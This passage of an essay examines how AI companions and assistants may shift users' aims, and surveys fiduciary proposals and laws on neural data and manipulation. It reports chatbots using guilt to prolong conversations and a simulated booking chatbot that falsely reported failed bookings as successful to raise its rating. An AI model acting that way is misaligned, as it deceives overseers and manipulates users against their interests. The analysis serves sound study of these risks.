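For *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), Julian De Freitas and colleagues at Harvard Business School studied 1,200 farewells on six popular companion apps. In more than a third, the chatbot used an emotional tactic to respond, such as making the user feel guilty or hinting at something they would miss. In experiments, such replies increased users' activity in the chat after the goodbye by up to 14 times. Curiosity and anger explained the increase better than enjoyment did, so it was poor evidence that people liked the extra conversation.

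How a company earns money affects how much it gains from longer use. A flat subscription brings in the same amount for one hour of use or fifty, and the company pays for the computing power behind every answer, so it profits more from renewals than from long conversations. Advertising usually brings in more when people see more ads, so a company that sells ads tends to gain from longer use.

Advertising has reached general assistants. In December 2025 Meta began using people's conversations with its AI in many countries to choose which posts and ads to show them, though it said it would exclude subjects such as health, religion and politics. In January 2026 OpenAI announced it would test ads in ChatGPT with American adults on the free version and the cheapest paid one. It promised to label the ads, keep them separate from answers and not let them influence what ChatGPT says. It also said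 it does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT.

If a company keeps promises like these, an ad for a removal firm below Ruth's answer need not affect the advice. The company would still earn more from some conversations than from others, and Ruth would have no way to check whether that had influenced later training. Under an arrangement like Meta's, the advice could be neutral while her remarks about Lisbon changed what she saw elsewhere. She might see flats for sale in the city where she already lives, for example.

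Erler and Müller suggest certifying AI advisers, as some countries certify human ones, and requiring a detailed justification for every recommendation. A justification would help Ruth find factual mistakes, but it might not reveal a conflict of interest, because there are good reasons both to stay and to go, and an adviser can leave one set out. The auditor's 1,000 questions would be more informative than a justification.

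The system's learned aims can also conflict with the company's. In the simulated trip-booking experiment described earlier, the chatbot learned to claim that failed bookings had worked. This improved its rating, but a travel company would lose money if its customers kept arriving at hotels without a reservation. If Ruth's assistant had learned a similar habit, new rules on advertising would not remove it. The company would have to find the habit and retrain the system.

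Companies also control updates, so they can change an adviser that people rely on without those people's consent. In April 2025, an update made GPT-4o more agreeable, and OpenAI restored the earlier version within days. In August it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, then gave paying users access to the old model again after many users complained. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. Clark and Chalmers suggested in 1998 that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person.

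*The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues that disrupting a system someone actively reasons with requires a justification proportionate to what the person loses, even if the system only supports their thinking and isn't part of their mind. It adds that users often have evidence the institution lacks about whether their reliance is harmful. Ruth knows things about her evenings that the company doesn't, but the assistant may also have changed her judgement. If the company had needed its users' consent for every product change, it would have found it harder to undo the April update. Kirk and colleagues describe this problem as a threat to the AI safety principle that people should be able to correct a system or switch it off. Strong attachment can make this harder even if the system doesn't resist.

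### Partners, competitors and good advisers

People already share goals without keeping track of whose they are. A couple married for thirty years may both want to live by the sea without remembering who wanted it first. Clark and Chalmers allow that one partner can hold some of the other's beliefs, and mention a basketball coach whose wife remembered people's names for him. They also suggest that a waiter who knows a customer's favourite meals might hold part of the customer's desires. Clark writes in *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025) that building hybrid thinking systems is part of human nature.

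This is a good reason not to treat every shared or borrowed goal as a loss. If Ruth and the assistant arrived at a plan together, she could still adopt it and live by it. But a husband who persuades his wife to choose Lisbon usually has to live with the result, and she can often tell what he stands to gain. The assistant's company faces almost none of the consequences if Ruth chooses badly. It is more like an employer or a bank, whose advice people have learned to treat with some suspicion because they know how it makes money.

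Competition gives companies a reason to behave well. If Ruth suspects that her assistant favours its maker, she can ask a rival's assistant the same question, which is also a simple version of the third test. Companies do compete on this point. In February 2026 Anthropic said it would keep ads out of Claude. It could change that policy, but for now users have an alternative.

Leaving protects people only if they notice a problem and still want to leave. It works well against obvious faults, such as rude answers or high prices, but less well against pleasant ones, since customers who enjoy being soothed may choose whichever company soothes them best. Ruth would also lose more by switching than someone who uses a chatbot for recipes, because the new assistant would know nothing about her. Kulveit and colleagues expect that avoiding AI systems altogether will become harder as more of social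 and cultural life passes through them.

A change of mind also isn't a sign that something has gone wrong. Mitelut and colleagues regard openness to persuasion as a useful product of evolution, and Kirk and colleagues accept that a system may use evidence and sound argument to help people change if they ask. An assistant that never disagreed with Ruth would be a poor adviser. An assistant might persuade her to go to Lisbon by pointing out that she has mentioned the translation in nearly every conversation about work, and that her worries concern the first month more than the job.

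Fiduciary duties, which require some human advisers to put a client's interests first, don't forbid this kind of persuasion. Ruth can also check it without knowing how the assistant works. She can look back at what she wrote, show the argument to her sister, and wait a week without opening the app. If the reasons still convince her after she learns what the company stood to gain, she has good grounds for treating the decision as her own.

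## 2021 to 2026: duties and laws meant to protect a person's own aims

Ruth has to remember to check her assistant's advice. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025) propose shifting more of that work to the makers of AI systems that connect to the brain. Under their proposal, such a system would owe its user a fiduciary duty, like that of a doctor or trustee.

### A duty of loyalty

The law imposes fiduciary duties where one party has power over another's affairs and the other can't easily check how it uses that power. Bhattacharjee and colleagues think brain-computer interfaces create an extreme case. People can see a mistyped word on the screen, but when an implant misreads a signal, they see only what the computer did next, often within milliseconds, and can't tell an error from a deliberate nudge.

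They describe three duties. Loyalty forbids the provider from putting profit or anyone else's interests above the user's welfare, and requires it to disclose conflicts of interest. Care requires the provider to test and monitor the system competently and to support the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality limits who may see the brain data. If the company behind Ruth's assistant owed her loyalty, then before the assistant advised her on the job in Lisbon, the company would have to tell her that it had no customers in Portugal.

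The proposal would build these duties into software by dividing the work between two models. One decodes the brain signals and proposes an action. The other, a "guardian" model, checks each proposed action against written fiduciary rules and blocks any that break them. Doctors, lawyers and ethicists would train the guardian by scoring its decisions in simulated cases, such as a request to share someone's recordings. It could also learn from examples of how human professionals handle such requests. Testers would then try to trick it, and independent review boards would look for subtle nudging that automatic checks had missed.

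The main example is a paralysed person who controls a robotic arm through an implant. The implant can detect brain activity that prepares a movement before the person is aware of intending to move. A system trained only for speed might start moving the arm at that point. The guardian would let the system make the arm more responsive, but not move it until the conscious intention appeared. The guardian would also regularly compare its readings of the early activity with the person's later deliberate actions. If the two diverged, the system would recalibrate to give the deliberate signals more weight.

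This check works for an arm because the person knows whether they meant to pick up the cup. It works less well for emotions and goals because the system may have changed the person's conscious intention. In December Ruth deliberately stays at home, so a guardian that compared the assistant's soothing with her conscious wishes would find no conflict.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise part of this difficulty. They warn that years of use could change the brain and make people more dependent, and they include monitoring for these slow effects in the duty of care. They also concede that a system may serve a measurable stand-in for the user's interests, and that it is hard to define those interests without overruling the user. They prefer that the system respond to a risky choice with warnings and clarifying questions rather than a refusal. That protects Ruth's freedom to decide, but the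 guardian still has no way to choose between her January aims and her December ones.

If a client makes a large gift to their solicitor, English courts presume that the solicitor influenced the client improperly. The solicitor then has to show that the client decided freely, usually by pointing to independent advice. A similar rule for AI layers would require the company to explain Ruth's new contentment, instead of leaving her to prove that the assistant caused it. This would be an improvement because the company has the records. But courts developed the rule for gifts and contracts, which have a date and a price. Ruth lost interest in the choir over many months, so a court would have no single transaction to examine.

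A company may also owe loyalty to people other than its users. The legal scholar Jack Balkin proposed that online platforms should be "information fiduciaries" for their users. Lina Khan and David Pozen objected in 2019 that directors already have duties to shareholders, who profit when users stay longer. Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that companies write users' interests into their charters, or that an independent trust hold the brain data and release it only on terms that favour users. These arrangements address the profit motive, but not behaviours that the AI system learned in training and that don't increase profit.

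The paper includes a model law that would impose all three duties on any business that collects or processes neural data. The law wouldn't apply to Ruth's assistant because it collects only words.

### Laws that protect brain data

To see what existing laws cover, suppose the company had told Ruth in January exactly how it would score and adjust the assistant, and she had agreed. Nobody would have deceived her, and she could leave whenever she liked.

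In 2021, Chile became the first country to give the brain special protection in its constitution. The reform, Law 21.383, requires science and technology to serve people and respect their physical and mental integrity. Legislators must also take special care to protect brain activity and the information that comes from it. Guido Girardi, then a senator, helped initiate the reform.

Girardi later bought an Insight, a headset from the San Francisco company Emotiv that collects information about the brain's electrical activity (Cornejo-Plaza, 2024). According to a summary by Mexico's Supreme Court, *Rol N° 105.065-2023 GIRARDI/EMOTIV INC* (SCJN, 2025), he recorded his brain activity under the free licence, even though it didn't let him export the recordings. He then brought a constitutional action over Emotiv's handling of the data. In August 2023 Chile's Supreme Court unanimously ordered the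 company to erase the data, the Thomson Reuters Foundation reported. The court also found that the headset lacked some of the approvals it needed, and referred it to the health and customs authorities.

The ruling was about who could keep a recording. Stanford Law School's *Even Chile's Neurorights Leave Inferred Mental Data in a Gray Zone* notes that Chile's constitution clearly protects more than the raw electrical signal, but doesn't settle how far protection extends once software turns that signal into a score or profile. That gap matters for an implant that computes how content its user is. Ruth's assistant doesn't measure her brain. Her lawyer could still appeal to the right to mental integrity, but would get little help from a ruling about stored brain data.

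American states have treated brain data as a matter of consumer privacy. In 2024 Colorado and California added neural data to the information their privacy laws treat as sensitive, and Montana and Connecticut passed their own laws in 2025. Colorado requires consent, but its definition covers only data that a business uses, or intends to use, to identify someone. The law might not cover a company that reads a customer's mood to adjust a headset and doesn't try to identify anyone. California's definition has no such condition, but it excludes anything a company infers from non-neural information, such as a person's messages.

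Bhattacharjee and colleagues criticise rules that treat all neural data alike, because a crude headset reading may reveal little more than other data the law already protects. Such rules can also be too narrow, since they don't cover Ruth's evening conversations.

UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which its member states adopted in November 2025, is broader but not binding. It calls for protecting freedom of thought, which UN News (2025) explains as people keeping control over their own mind and body. A summary by three of UNESCO's national commissions lists provisions closely related to emotional steering. They call on governments to prevent manipulation, especially by devices that exploit the brain's dopamine reward system, and to address the ethical questions that nudging and "closed-loop environments" raise. They also call for products such as earbuds with neural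 sensors to have a simple way to opt out.

According to Inside Privacy's *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*, UNESCO's recommendation also asks governments to ban the manipulative use of neural data in recommender systems, and to prohibit enhancements that undermine a person's identity. It covers heart rate, eye movements and other bodily data when someone uses them to infer a mental state. The guidance probably wouldn't apply to Ruth's assistant on her phone, where it reads only what she writes, but probably would if the assistant moved into an earbud and read her pulse. In either case, a government would first have to pass a law. *Inside Privacy* notes that UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI partly inspired one such law, the European Union's AI Act.

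### Laws against manipulation and dependence

Article 5 of the AI Act has banned certain manipulative AI systems since February 2025, whether or not they use brain data. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work beyond a person's awareness, or techniques that are purposefully manipulative or deceptive.
- The aim or the effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
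- The person therefore makes a decision they would not otherwise have made.
- This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

A separate ban covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. It too applies only where the system distorts behaviour in a way that leads to significant harm. The ban does not list loneliness, although a lawyer might argue that it is part of someone's social situation.

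Some of the explanatory text at the front of the Act would help Ruth. Under it, harm can build up over time, and the company need not have intended it. The text also mentions brain-machine interfaces as a possible means of manipulation. But each of the Act's conditions is an obstacle for her, and the Act seems better suited to a chatbot that talks someone into handing over their savings. The soothing is open and she agreed to it, so it is hard to call deceptive. A company that only followed its ratings would deny manipulating anyone on purpose. Ruth would have to show that she would otherwise have stayed in the choir, which is the question about causes that only a long trial could answer. A court would also have to accept that losing a hobby and a friend is significant harm.

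The same text exempts lawful medical treatment that follows medical standards, for example with the patient's explicit consent. Scangos's patient couldn't feel the bursts of current, so they were subliminal in the ordinary sense, but this exemption would presumably cover them. A company selling a similar device to healthy people who wanted to feel calmer could not rely on the exemption.

California's law on companion chatbots, SB 243, has applied since January 2026 to systems that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must make clear that the companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must by default remind users known to be minors to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue. An early draft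 also restricted unpredictable rewards that keep people chatting, but legislators removed that provision. Ruth is an adult who knows she is talking to software, so the company that provides her AI could comply with the law while the AI continued to soothe her.

China's rules come closest to her situation. Five government bodies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of AI Human-Like Interaction Services in April 2026, and the measures took effect on 15 July. They cover AI that imitates a person's character and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. Customer service, work assistants and teaching tools fall outside the rules unless they involve such interaction, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

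Article 8 of the measures forbids providers from catering to users so excessively that it induces emotional dependence or addiction and damages the users' real relationships. It also forbids psychological manipulation that leads users to make unreasonable decisions against their legitimate interests. Under Article 10, providers may not make it a goal of the service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. Neither article makes an exception for users who consent.

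If a regulator concluded that the assistant had made Ruth dependent and caused her to lose a friend, her agreement in January would therefore not excuse the company under Article 8. The company could avoid Article 10 more easily, because its stated goal is only that its users feel better in the evening. Neither article would protect her unfinished translation of the novel, because the harm there is not to a relationship.

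The more mechanical rules would catch some abuses, but not the kind in Ruth's case. Providers must show a reminder after every two hours of continuous use, but Ruth rarely talks for more than one hour at a time. When a user asks to leave, the provider must stop promptly and may not prolong the conversation, which would outlaw the guilt-inducing farewells that De Freitas found in companion apps. The provider must submit a safety assessment before launch and again when a service reaches a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. The assessment covers hours of use and the handling of emergencies, but not whether users have given up things they used to care about.

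If no other law sets a penalty, the fine for a serious violation is at most 100,000 yuan (about $15,000), or 200,000 yuan if someone's life or health has been harmed. For a company with a million users, 100,000 yuan is a tenth of a yuan per user. Regulators can also order a service to close, which is a much stronger deterrent. Companies seem to have taken the measures seriously. Xinhua (2026) reported that Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the largest Chinese AI platforms, had announced they would suspend their AI agent features. Latham & Watkins thinks the measures are unlikely to apply to providers based abroad.

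Xin Yanyan (2026), a researcher at Fudan University, compared a draft of the measures with the companion laws of New York and California. She writes that American legislators let users decide how deep a relationship with an AI becomes and intervene mainly to prevent suicide and self-harm, whereas China regulates the relationship itself. The Chinese approach covers Ruth's case because it lets officials judge that a relationship she likes is bad for her. The measures also require the content of these services to respect "core socialist values", so officials can use them to impose the state's idea of a good life as well as to protect people from a company's.

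Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin (2026) criticise the measures for defining terms imprecisely and leaving the position of the regulated companies unclear. They also find the classification of vulnerable people too crude, and recommend taking a user's mental condition into account. The measures provide extra safeguards for two groups, minors and the elderly. Ruth belongs to neither, so age is a poor guide to who is vulnerable here.

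| Rule | Privacy | Deception or manipulation | Dependence | Changed wants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chile's constitution | Yes, for brain activity | Not directly | No | Perhaps, through mental integrity |
| US state laws on neural data | Yes, for neural data | No | No | No |
| UNESCO's recommendation (not binding) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly, through freedom of thought and identity |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No | Yes, if significant harm is likely | Only as part of such harm | Only if they lead to a harmful decision |
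| California's chatbot law | No | Yes, about whether the companion is human | Break reminders for minors | No |
| China's measures | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only through harm to relationships or decisions |

### Whether the mind needs new rights

Some scientists and lawyers want to fill the last column with new human rights, which they call neurorights. Rafael Yuste, a neuroscientist at Columbia University, founded the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for rights to mental privacy, personal identity, free will, fair access to enhancement and protection from bias. He told the Thomson Reuters Foundation that the Emotiv ruling was "a real foot in the door". In 2017, Marcello Ienca and Roberto Andorno proposed a right to psychological continuity, which would protect people from others altering their identity without consent. Of these proposals, this is the closest to a right against value drift.

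The legal scholar Christoph Bublitz criticized the foundation's list in *Novel Neurorights: From Nonsense to Substance* (2022). International law already protects freedom of thought, and the European Union's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects mental integrity. Adding loosely worded rights could weaken these protections, since a government might argue that whatever the new list leaves out was never protected. A right to free will is especially hard to apply, because philosophers don't agree on what free will is and a judge would have to decide whether an advertisement violates it. The physician and ethicist Joseph Fins warned in the same year that Chile's reform might hold back research that people with brain injuries need.

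Defenders reply that broad rights often do little until someone specifies how they apply to a new technology, as happened with genetic information. Courts have rarely had to decide what freedom of thought forbids, partly because nobody could interfere with thoughts directly. A specific text gives judges a rule to apply and companies a rule to consult before they design a product.

The Emotiv case supports both sides. The constitution gave the court a reason to treat brain recordings as special, but ordinary privacy and product laws can provide the same remedies, erasing personal data and checking a product's approvals. New rights over brain data may therefore duplicate old ones without doing much harm. The charge of vagueness is more serious for rights meant to protect a person's aims. A court applying a right to keep one's identity would have to distinguish Ruth's loss of interest in singing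 from the enthusiasm of the man whose friend dragged him out running. The obvious test is whether the person consented, but Ruth did consent, so that test would not protect her.

### Safeguards and their limits

Practical arrangements could protect Ruth even before anyone settles what her identity consists of. The simplest is to ask for her consent again at intervals. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a version they call dynamic consent, in which the system pauses when it detects confusion or pressure and explains the choice again. But in December Ruth is neither confused nor under pressure, and would happily renew. Her renewal would mean more if somebody outside the company asked her, showed her what she had said in January, and told her what had changed in the assistant since then. The service could also stop unless she actively renewed it, so that the company no longer benefited if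 she did nothing. If the requests came too often, she would click through them, as most people do with cookie notices.

To compare her life with and without the assistant, she might stop using it for a month each year and see which interests came back. In the first days, she could mistake sadness at losing the assistant for proof that she needs it. A pause in March would come while the choir still had a place for her, but one in December might only show her what she had lost. For someone with an implant that treats severe depression, a month without stimulation could be dangerous, so doctors would have to use shorter breaks or lower settings.

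Ruth could also record her aims in advance. Psychiatry has a precedent in the self-binding directive, recognised in Dutch law, in which a person with a recurring mental illness writes down, while well, when doctors should treat them even if they later object. It takes effect when the person can no longer make a reasonable decision about treatment. Ruth never reaches that point, so if she wrote in January that she must keep singing, neither a doctor nor a judge would enforce it against her in December. The record could still prompt a conversation, though it may not be a perfect guide to her aims, because people writing such lists in January tend to include things they only think they ought to want.

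A right to keep a device would have helped the Australian woman who lost her seizure-warning implant when its maker ran out of money, but implants also need maintenance. When the American company Second Sight stopped supporting its retinal implants around 2020, some blind people were left with devices in their eyes that nobody could repair. To be useful, a right to keep an implant would need to come with either money set aside for maintenance or technical documents that another company could work from.

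A right to have a device removed raises the opposite difficulty. UNESCO's recommendation, as *Inside Privacy* describes it, would let people decide at any time whether to use neurotechnology. Turning an implant off is usually easy, but removing it requires another operation. If a patient wants the implant removed while the stimulation is on but not while it is off, or the reverse, doctors must decide which wishes to follow, as they did for the Dutch man with Parkinson's disease.

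Ruth could stop using a chat assistant without surgery, but she would normally lose the record of how it had influenced her. China's measures require providers to let users copy their chat histories. With a copy, Ruth or her sister could read what the assistant had said on the Thursdays when Ruth stayed at home.
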